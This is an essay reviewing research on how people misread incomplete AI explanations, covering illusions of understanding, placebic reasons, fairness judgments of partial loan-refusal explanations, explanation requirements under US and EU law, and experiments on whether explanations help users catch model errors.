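An explanation of one decision leaves out how the system treats other people. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied what people conclude about a whole model from such explanations. Their participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Based on SHAP values, cells were red where a feature raised the estimate and blue where it lowered it. Participants could also call up new requests or invent their own to see how the estimate changed.

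The researchers tested 107 crowd workers with university degrees, who rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at five points.

| Stage | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's predictions only | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output in eight questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.64 |

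They got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, when guessing would have given 1.86. The explanations had made them feel they understood the AI better, but they ended up less confident than before they had seen any. Another 40 people did the study under supervision on a video call and took much longer. They scored only slightly better, averaging 2.85, but their self-ratings had already fallen from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to put their understanding into words.

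Single cases mislead because a feature's effect can depend on the other features. Suppose that having children raises the estimated risk for single applicants and lowers it for married ones. A reader who looks at only three applicants, all married, will conclude that children lower the risk, since every coloured cell she has seen supports that. Chromik and colleagues heard six of the supervised participants form rules like this as they thought aloud during the task. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, until he looked at more requests and found an exception. Some participants assumed that increasing a feature's value would always move the estimate in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it did not.

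The researchers had asked these participants to work out how the AI behaved overall, though, so they were generalising on purpose. They did this badly and overrated how well they had done, but the experiment does not show that a loan officer who reads one explanation to decide one case would draw conclusions about all the others. The final drop in self-ratings is also hard to interpret, since a poor test result would probably make anyone less confident, with or without explanations.

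### Omissions that careful reading cannot reveal

The explanations in these experiments were not meant to hide anything objectionable, but in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a method for generating explanations that mislead people into trusting a model they should not trust. They report that these explanations manipulated domain experts' trust in a user study.

An explanation can match a model's outputs very closely and still hide its biases. Suppose a lender's model penalises applicants for their ethnicity, in a city where ethnicity is closely linked to district. A simple set of rules about district and debt could then reproduce nearly all of the model's decisions without mentioning ethnicity. An expert who checked the rules against past decisions would find that they fitted, and might conclude that the model was fair.

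Xuan and colleagues point out that people cannot uncover the bias in such an explanation even if they interpret it correctly. This problem differs from the one in their own study. An attentive reader can see that a bar chart does not show the direction of an effect, but she cannot tell from the rules about district and debt that the model also uses ethnicity. To discover that, someone would have to examine the model itself, for example by changing only the applicant's ethnicity and seeing whether the decision changes.

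### Omission, wording or ordinary assumptions?

Omission alone does not explain why people misread honest explanations. The model architecture contained the entire model, and people still drew conclusions that the researchers counted as unsupported. For instance, people in the decision-tree group tended to assume that the feature at the top of the flowchart was the most important, which isn't necessarily so.

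The test probably accounts for part of the result. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. Based on that average and the estimates in the first table, they chose it about 28% of the time when it was right and 19% of the time when it was wrong. People taking a quiz may expect the material to contain the answer, and some might never have thought about which factor mattered most if the researchers hadn't asked.

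Some of the "mistakes" may also have been sensible uses of general knowledge. Many people know that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people. A participant who agreed that higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk got no credit because the chart did not show it, but she may well have been right about the model. Relying on general knowledge could also be why people who got the feature-importance question wrong were so confident.

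A third possible cause is that people ordinarily assume a speaker mentions what matters. If a doctor brings up two of a patient's seven test results, the patient will reasonably suppose that those two are the important ones. That assumption was wrong for the decision surface. The researchers had picked its two features at random from those with any influence on the model, but the note in the decision-tree version called them "the two selected factors" without saying how they had been selected. People still tended to take them for the most important. If this assumption is the cause, the readers reasoned soundly, and the fault lies with designers who let readers assume the wrong reason for the choice of features.

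This convincingly explains mistakes about which features matter most. It is weaker at explaining mistakes about the direction of an effect, or why some listeners thought of lyrics, because in those cases people seem to have relied on what they already believed about health or music. Researchers could test the explanation by telling half the participants that software had picked the two features at random. If far fewer people in that half than in the other called those features the most important, the assumption would be the main cause.

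### Would stating the limits help?

Xuan and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to tell readers what an explanation does not show, because nobody could list everything it leaves unspecified, and readers might not understand the list or apply it. They suggest combining explanations that make up for each other's gaps, for example by adding a feature-importance chart to a counterfactual.

They did not test either remedy, and the combination could cause a new mistake. Their feature-importance chart describes the model as a whole, so a patient might think the longest bar shows the main reason for her own result. If tests show that readers of counterfactuals often make one particular mistake, a warning can address just that mistake with a sentence such as "These are the easiest changes, not necessarily the main reasons."

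The music experiment offers some indirect evidence, since readers can infer from a complete list of inputs what the system does not use. People still imagined inputs that were not on the list, but those who referred to it named more real features than imaginary ones. They may already have been more careful people. Participants also consulted the general sheets much less often than the explanations of particular songs and artists, which suggests that warnings should appear next to the results they concern. Kulesza and colleagues propose letting users move from a concrete explanation to more general information when they want it.

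*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment with a similar design, using explanations of the data behind an AI system. People who could open the details step by step took in much more information than those who saw only a summary, and reported about the same mental effort. People who saw all the details at once did not consistently give better critiques than those who saw only a summary. Participants still preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them.

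## Why do people stop asking after an incomplete explanation?

The refused applicant could have written back to ask whether anything besides her debt had counted against her. She didn't, because the letter seemed to have answered her question. *False closure* means treating the question "why?" as settled, and no longer asking it, when the missing information would have mattered. It happens when a reader finds an explanation easy to read, feels that she understands, and stops looking for more.

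Not everyone who stops at an incomplete explanation has made this mistake. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) starts from the premise that scientific explanations are always incomplete and argues that scientists can guard against illusions of understanding by treating explanations as provisional. A loan applicant can do the same. If she thinks "debt was one reason, and there may be others" and stops asking because she no longer wants the loan, the omission has not harmed her.

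### Clarity as a signal to stop

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easily someone takes in information. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) cites experiments in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or printed in a more legible font. This habit is often sensible, because ease is a good guide to truth for anyone who meets more true statements than false ones, according to an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach that Nguyen also cites. Ease is a worse guide to whether a chatbot's account of itself is true, because a wrong account may read just as smoothly.

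People have far more questions than they can pursue, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough about one. Nguyen proposes that they go by feeling, continuing while they are confused and stopping once they have a sense of clarity. They may still return to the question later, but it now ranks below more pressing ones. Anyone who wants to protect a flawed account from scrutiny therefore only has to make it feel clear before the reader reaches the flaw.

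Nguyen accepts that ease alone may seem too weak to end an important inquiry. A more plausible cause is a fuller feeling of understanding, in which scattered facts fit together and new cases become easy to explain. His main examples are conspiracy theories and the scores institutions use to sum up complicated things, but the idea also applies to the lender's letter. After reading it, the applicant can tell her family why she was refused and predict what will happen when she clears the debt. He presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

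Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, describes the sense of understanding as a kind of confidence that a question has been answered, which hindsight strengthens. He notes that the physician Galen must have had it when he blamed melancholy on black bile, and that Darwin found natural selection "so satisfactory" as an explanation. Since the feeling accompanied both a false theory and a true one, it could not have shown which was true. Trout adds that it can be comforting enough that people stop looking for further explanation, though the psychological research he relies on is about overconfidence and hindsight, not about when people stop asking.

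Hindsight bias may be especially strong in the people a decision is about, because they usually learn the reason after the result. An applicant who knows she was refused can probably find something in her file that makes the refusal look predictable, and a refusal letter that mentions it will feel right to her.

People may also stop without feeling that they understand. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski uses *need for closure* to mean the desire for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. An applicant with a strong need for closure might accept "debt" as the explanation only because it ends the uncertainty.

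### The illusion of explanatory depth

Xuan and colleagues connected their results with the illusion of explanatory depth, which takes its name from experiments that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, work. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

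Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them than before. They overestimated their understanding more for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

Chromik and colleagues suspect several causes, including one directly related to stopping. Unlike naming a capital city, explaining a cause has no clear end point, so people have trouble telling whether their explanation is complete. They also suspect that people who can name a system's main parts often assume they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. Similarly, the applicant's letter gives her something to do about the refusal, and she may mistake that for knowing how the lender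 decided.

Psychologists still disagree about why the ratings fall. The obvious explanation is that people find particular gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain a zipper. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, so part of the fall may reflect a general loss of confidence. In nine studies described in the magazine The Psychologist, people spent a few seconds reflecting on whether they could explain an object to an expert, step by step and with no gaps. This lowered their ratings almost as much as typing out an explanation.

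These experiments concern what people believe they know about familiar objects, and an explanation from an AI system could reduce or increase their overconfidence. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that overconfidence will increase as answers become easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. The ratings don't show whether overconfident people ask fewer questions, since someone who wrongly believes that she understands zippers may still enjoy reading about them.

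### Reasons with nothing in them

If a feeling of clarity is enough to end an inquiry, an explanation might work even when it contains no information. In 1978 the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz published an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a library's copying machine. A researcher asked to go first, and Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, report how often people agreed when the researcher had only five pages to copy:

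| Reason given | Agreed |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% |

The second reason is *placebic*, meaning that it has the form of an explanation but adds nothing, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. When the researcher had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason lost its effect. People apparently considered the reason more carefully when agreeing was more inconvenient. This suggests that they may also examine the explanation for a loan decision more carefully, but that empty reasons would work best in the small decisions for which people use AI systems all day.

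Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations, one saw placebic explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and one saw real explanations, which covered calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty.

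| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Found the scope and content of the explanations just right | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The people who learned nothing were as satisfied with the amount of explanation as those who learned something. This resembles false closure, but the groups were so small that the researchers ran no statistical tests. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 9% that chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 0 versus 4 salads.

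Another problem is that one of the placebic explanations promised that the recommended meal would give "the best result", a promise the group without explanations did not see. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to an empty "because". The real explanations also gave little information, which made it easier for the placebic ones to match them.

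Empty or misleading reasons can also fail to persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at Eurovision, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some participants also saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions, which far more people probably have about pop songs than about credit scores.

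### When stopping makes sense

Every further question takes time, and the answer may be useless. People can therefore sensibly stop asking when another answer probably isn't worth the effort, even if it would have helped them.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) model this mathematically in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treating explanation as a search for common ground. For example, an engineer explaining a medical AI that combines many decision trees might succeed by comparing it to seeking second opinions, which a doctor already understands. But the engineer doesn't know in advance which comparison will work.

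In the model, the explainer knows N concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares K of them with the listener. The explainer tries the others one at a time, and the explanation succeeds as soon as one of them is shared. On average this takes

*expected number of attempts = N ÷ (K + 1)*

An explainer who knows 300 concepts needs 10 attempts on average if the listener shares 29 of them, and 100 if the listener shares only two. An explainer who knows more but has the same common ground with the listener takes longer, because there are more wrong starting points.

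Neither side knows K, so they have to estimate it, and each failure makes them more pessimistic. They should continue only while

*B × (shared concepts still expected ÷ concepts left to try) > cost of the next attempt*

where B is the benefit of success. Suppose a patient would give ten minutes of her time to understand a system's advice, each attempt takes three minutes, and she considers every amount of common ground equally likely. Her chance of success is one in two on the first attempt, about one in three on the second and one in four on the third. The next attempt is therefore worth 5 minutes at first, then about 3.3, then 2.5. She should give up after two failures, even if the third attempt would have succeeded. Someone who is confident from the start that common ground exists should persist for longer.

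Truong and colleagues conclude that an explanation can fail even between honest, motivated people who communicate perfectly and share some knowledge. The user must then reject the system's output or accept it on trust. They compare this trust to trusting a calculator because of its record, and recommend that developers establish AI systems' reliability through independent checks.

The argument shows convincingly that giving up can be rational, but it is less convincing that giving up is "inevitable", because a user who cannot get a satisfactory explanation may still be able to test the output or ask another expert. The model is not supported by human data, and it assumes that users know how large the AI's store of knowledge is, which seems unrealistic for a general chatbot.

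The model also describes a different situation from false closure, because its patient knows that the explanation has failed and decides that another attempt isn't worth the time, whereas the loan applicant thinks hers has succeeded. She would gladly have spent ten minutes on a letter before spending her savings on the debt, but she saw nothing left to ask. Outside their model, Truong and colleagues recognise the danger that a language model that wins trust with superficial explanations now may lead people to demand fewer explanations later.

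### What users of chatbots do next

Records of real conversations show how people behave outside experiments. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 98,007 chatbot conversations from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have theirs recorded. They paired each answer with the user's next message and found 368,644 pairs where the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

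A language model sorted these replies into three kinds. *Checking* meant asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or proposing a correction. *Accepting* meant carrying on without visibly doing either. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of cases and carried on in the other 71.3%.

They rarely had much to inspect. Based on a count of key phrases, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin estimate that correcting for false matches would lower the ratio of these appeals to web addresses from about 24:1 to 16:1.

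Users checked and challenged answers that appealed to authority somewhat more often than other answers, even after Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic, the chatbot and the length of the answer. Users also scrutinised answers more often when they included disclaimers or suggestions to verify them. This is evidence against the idea that users stop asking questions whenever an answer sounds well supported, but it doesn't show that the phrases caused the scrutiny. Contentious questions may lead chatbots to give more references and users to raise more objections.

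The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of what the user would do next. A statistical model using only features of the answer scored 0.551, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using the conversation's opening topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.592. The amount of questioning also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). People who run a chatbot's code quickly find out whether it works, and this may prompt more questions than the chatbot's wording does.

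Everyone in the data sent another message, because Biswas and Lin excluded answers that received no reply, so the 71.3% is not the share of people who stopped asking. The figures omit the clearest case of stopping, a user who reads an explanation, feels satisfied and closes the window. Among those who stayed, "accepting" could include users who asked for more detail without questioning what they had been told, or who checked the answer on another website before continuing.

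The logs also don't show whether users needed to ask a question. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct or whether they left out anything important, so many users may have been right to carry on. The model's sorting of replies is also uncertain. One person reviewed 200 replies of each kind and agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

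### Who actually stopped?

There is much less direct evidence that people stop asking questions than that they feel they understand. Rozenblit and Keil measured how people rated their own knowledge. Eiband and colleagues recorded ratings and meal choices, but their app could not answer questions. The copying machine experiment measured behaviour, but that behaviour was granting a favour, and people may have known that the reason they were given was empty.

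Chromik and colleagues cite two observations that come closer to showing why people stop asking. Collaris and colleagues noticed that users of their system did not question its explanations of individual predictions, even when the researchers provoked them to. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists and engineers took charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model. Kim and colleagues also measured follow-up questions in their chatbot experiments. None of this establishes the whole sequence, in which an easy explanation makes a person feel they understand, so they don't ask a question that would have changed what they did.

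An experiment could test the sequence by refusing people a loan and giving them no reason, one true reason or all the reasons, then letting them ask the lender questions before deciding how to spend their savings. Each question would cost a little, and a successful second application would earn a reward. The results would point to false closure if people given one reason felt as well informed as those given all of them, asked no more questions, and then spent their money on a change that could not get them the loan. It would not be enough for the group with one reason to ask fewer questions than the group with none, since the reason might have answered what they wanted to know.

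## How do people judge a decision about them when told only part of the reason?

A loan officer who doubts a system's output can reject it, but an applicant who is refused a loan cannot. She can accept the decision, contest it, or change something and apply again, and each requires different information. To get a different result, she needs to know what would change the decision. To contest it, she needs to know whether anything improper, perhaps her district, counted against her. To accept it with good reason, she needs grounds for thinking the lender treated her fairly.

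Most research on decision subjects asks people how fair a decision seems. *Distributive* fairness concerns the outcome, *procedural* fairness the way the decision-maker reached it, and *informational* fairness whether people got an adequate explanation. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge a system mainly by their own picture of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. If that is right, a partial explanation could make a decision seem fairer without making it fairer.

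### A lower grade than expected

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied students in an online course, who had a real stake in how their essays were graded. Each student graded their own essay and received grades from several fellow students. Software then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders, but most students assumed they got a simple average.

Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see one of three messages with their grade, which software had calculated by adjusting the grades their peers gave. The shortest message described it only as "the grade you received from your peers". The second added that a statistical procedure had corrected the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. The third also showed each peer's grade and how the software had adjusted these to reach the final one.

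The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Their trust score, from 0 to 6, was the average of these ratings. Kizilcec counted students as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points higher than their peers had.

| Message | Trust, disappointed students | Trust, other students |
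|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of information had no overall effect on trust. It affected trust only among disappointed students, who trusted the system about as much as other students did when they read about the procedure, but clearly less when they saw either of the other messages. Kizilcec explains this with the theory of procedural justice, in which people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure was fair. The individual grades may have confused the disappointed students or drawn their attention back to the outcome.

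Designers have only thin evidence for concluding that some transparency builds trust and too much destroys it. Kizilcec compared disappointed students with the others for each message, but did not directly test the rise and fall in trust among the disappointed students. If about half the students in each group were disappointed, the rise of 0.70 was about 1.8 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce, and the fall of 0.95 was about 2.3, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

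The second message disclosed the procedure but also presented the adjustment as a correction for unfair graders, so students may have responded to this reassurance rather than to the information. The study did not check whether the grades were right, and a student who saw that her peers had disagreed widely might have had good reason to trust the result less. The highest trust score in the table came from students who were content with their grade and did not know that software had changed it.

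A much larger experiment found evidence against any overall effect of transparency, although the researchers had predicted that a balanced level would do best. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) had 929 people judge AI systems that allocated resources in four scenarios. They varied whether the outcome was favourable and whether transparency was low, balanced or high. Whether people got what they wanted was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance. An unfavourable outcome in an online scenario probably hurts less than a bad grade on one's own essay.

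### More detail about a refusal

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) tested explanations of loan refusals. They trained a model on home loan data and showed 397 people two applications that it had refused. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. The other groups also learned that an automated system had made the decision, and each saw everything the previous group had, plus one more kind of explanation. Participants rated informational fairness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

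| Information | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Had enough information to judge fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| + factors and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| + order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| + three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

The last column includes everyone who left the question about missing information blank, so it probably overstates how well informed people felt. Even so, people with more information found the explanation more adequate. Trust also rose with more information, but by less, and not significantly at any single step in the table.

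The participants' comments suggest why. The list of factors showed that the system considered gender, which many found irrelevant or wrong. Many felt better when they learned that gender was the least important of the 11 factors. But the order did not show how much each factor counted, and even the least important factor can decide a close case. One participant wrote that not knowing how far gender affected the outcome "seems to be a deficiency".

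The counterfactuals were also partial. Schoeffer and colleagues surveyed 20 researchers about which factors an applicant could act on, and used only the top five in the counterfactuals. Those five did not include credit history, the most important factor in the model. Yet nobody who saw the counterfactuals asked why the system had refused the applicants, while people in every other group did.

People in this group may have thought the question was answered when it wasn't, since people often read more into a counterfactual than it contains. But they also had the most information, so some of them may have been right. Others still asked about the thresholds for approval or the choice of factors.

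Nobody in this experiment had actually been refused a loan. The first group was also the only one that did not learn that the decision was automated, so the first step in the table combines two changes. More seriously, the researchers never varied how fair the system was, so they could not tell whether people trusted it because it deserved trust. As they point out, fuller explanations of an untrustworthy system should ideally make people feel better informed and trust it less.

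### An unfair system with a detailed explanation

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, ran a test of this kind with a model that used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

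The researchers showed eight candidates to 83 crowd workers in three groups. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. The second also saw how accurate the model was. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair.

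People in the third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75%. They also reported more trust than the first group. The first group rated the model's fairness with respect to race 3.9 out of 7 on average, and the other two groups each rated it 4.8. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

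The extra information misled people through what it left out. Charts of grades and class rank implied that the model used those measures. The profiles of similar candidates showed their actual exam results but not the model's predictions. This hid the fact that the model would have predicted failure for every Black man.

Correll and colleagues designed these explanations to mislead, so the results don't show how often ordinary explanations have this effect. The groups were small, and their answers to the questions about gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. But the experiment shows that trust in a system can rise with the amount of explanation even when the system is plainly unfair.

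People can respond to unfairness when the explanation reveals it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions. Those who had an AI's help and saw visual explanations of its bias made fairer decisions than those who had its help without explanations or decided alone. However, the explanations made the platform harder to use and did not significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the AI. Together, the two experiments suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than the amount.

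Neither experiment involved decision subjects, who may look harder for unfairness when they stand to lose from it. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes a design closer to their situation. Participants apply for simulated loans, can try to raise their credit level, receive a real bonus that depends on the results, and then rate the AI's fairness. Researchers could add full and partial refusal letters to this design to test whether people who feel fairly treated also change the right thing.

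### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely check an explanation because they don't know the system's real reasons. Online advertising is a partial exception because advertisers choose what kind of person should see their ads. For *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) ran their own ads on Facebook and compared the targeting they had chosen with the reasons users saw after clicking "Why am I seeing this ad?" The reasons were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

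According to the news site Quartz, a typical explanation gave one reason and then added that "there may be other reasons", such as the user's location. The explanation could mention location even when the researchers had not used it to target users, so a warning that an explanation is incomplete can itself mislead. Users also could not tell from the word "may" whether the added reason applied to them.

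Omissions could also conceal discrimination. Suppose an employer shows a job advertisement only to football fans under 40. An explanation that mentions football but not age would be true but would hide the age limit. A 55-year-old would never see the advertisement, and so would get no explanation at all. Facebook told Quartz that it reviews advertisements before publication and aims to catch advertisers who try to disguise their targeting. Users have to rely on the company for this because they cannot see what the review missed.

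As with the grades, users may not like the most detailed explanation best. Quartz reports that people preferred being told that they were loyal to a brand over being told which purchases they had made, though they also wanted explanations to be specific.

Facebook later announced improvements, but Oana Goga, one of the researchers, argued in 2019 that the explanations were still obscure and misleading (Goga, in *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*). These findings describe the button as it worked then, and the current version would need a new test with known targeting. That test would still cover only the advertiser's choices. Facebook's software also selects who in the advertiser's target audience sees the ad, and the advertiser doesn't know why it selects those people.

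### Would "debt" satisfy the law?

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit to be specific and to "indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards. "Debt" is specific enough, and would be sufficient if it were the only principal reason.

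That is hard to argue in the case of the invented applicant, whose district and credit history together lost her more points than her debt did. A letter that named all three factors would be much safer legally. But the rule's wording does not require the lender to state how many points each factor lost her or what would reverse the decision, so a letter could comply without preventing her mistake.

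European law requires a fuller explanation when a decision is automated. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had turned a customer down after the agency's automated credit check. The contract would have cost only €10 a month and her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had found that the agency failed to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice.

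The Court answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her personal data the system used. A lender that gave only "debt" as its reason would fail this test, because the applicant would not learn that it had also used her district and credit history. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a justification that is only plausible and was produced after the decision. A lender that asked a language model to write a convincing reason for each refusal would not have described its procedure.

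The company does not have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and closed proceedings are available where trade secrets are involved. It is less clear how much the company must reveal about the weight of each factor. A lender could list all four factors and describe in general terms how it adds them up, and the applicant would still not know that clearing her debt would leave her five points short.

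Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). The word "main" allows a company to leave out minor factors. But the district accounted for a third of the points against the applicant, so a letter that mentioned only debt would probably fall short of this requirement too.

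Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems the article covers. Applicants can therefore count on the right only from then.

Both European rights require the person to ask for an explanation. The phone customer had an obvious reason to ask, because she was refused despite her good credit score. An applicant who has already received a clear and true reason may see no need to ask.

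## When do explanations lead people to follow wrong advice?

A loan officer, unlike the applicant, can overrule the system. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help her recognise when to do so, because the reasons given for a mistaken recommendation should look mistaken too. Suppose a scoring tool recommends refusal because of a debt that the applicant has already repaid. If the tool shows that the debt was the main factor, the officer can check the file, see that the debt is gone and reject the recommendation. This works only if the explanation contains some sign of the error and the officer checks.

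### Early tests

In the first experiments, people who saw explanations often made better decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better still. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them notice its errors.

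Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a guide to the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the law school questions, it was a short argument that a researcher prepared for whichever answer the AI gave.

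The AI's advice helped people, but adding explanations made no significant difference to their overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind the answer. But on the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

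The overall result is fairly solid, because each group had about 100 people and the results were similar across the three tasks. The result for wrong answers is weaker, because the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven law school questions, and all participants saw the same items. On the book reviews, the explanations even made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

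*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how the whole model works. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The simplest formula used only size and number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

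The crucial case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, however few bedrooms there were. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but in the first experiment they corrected the error less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

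In the third experiment, people guessed all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people shown a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

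The formula explained the model completely and exactly, so this mistake cannot have been caused by something the explanation left out. The formula also did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, so it had not simply made them trust the model more. However, the participants were lay people who earned a flat fee, and a formula for the whole model differs from an explanation of one prediction.

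### A sign of competence

Researchers have proposed three accounts of why explanations fail to expose errors, and each leads to different predictions. According to the *competence account*, people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent. A colleague who can give reasons usually knows more than one who can't, and a loan officer may assume the same of a scoring tool without examining its reasons.

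If this is right, explanations should make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and their content should matter little. The beer reviews and the nutrition app fit this prediction, but the book reviews do not. In the nutrition app, empty explanations led as many people to choose the salad as real ones did.

### Is checking worth the effort?

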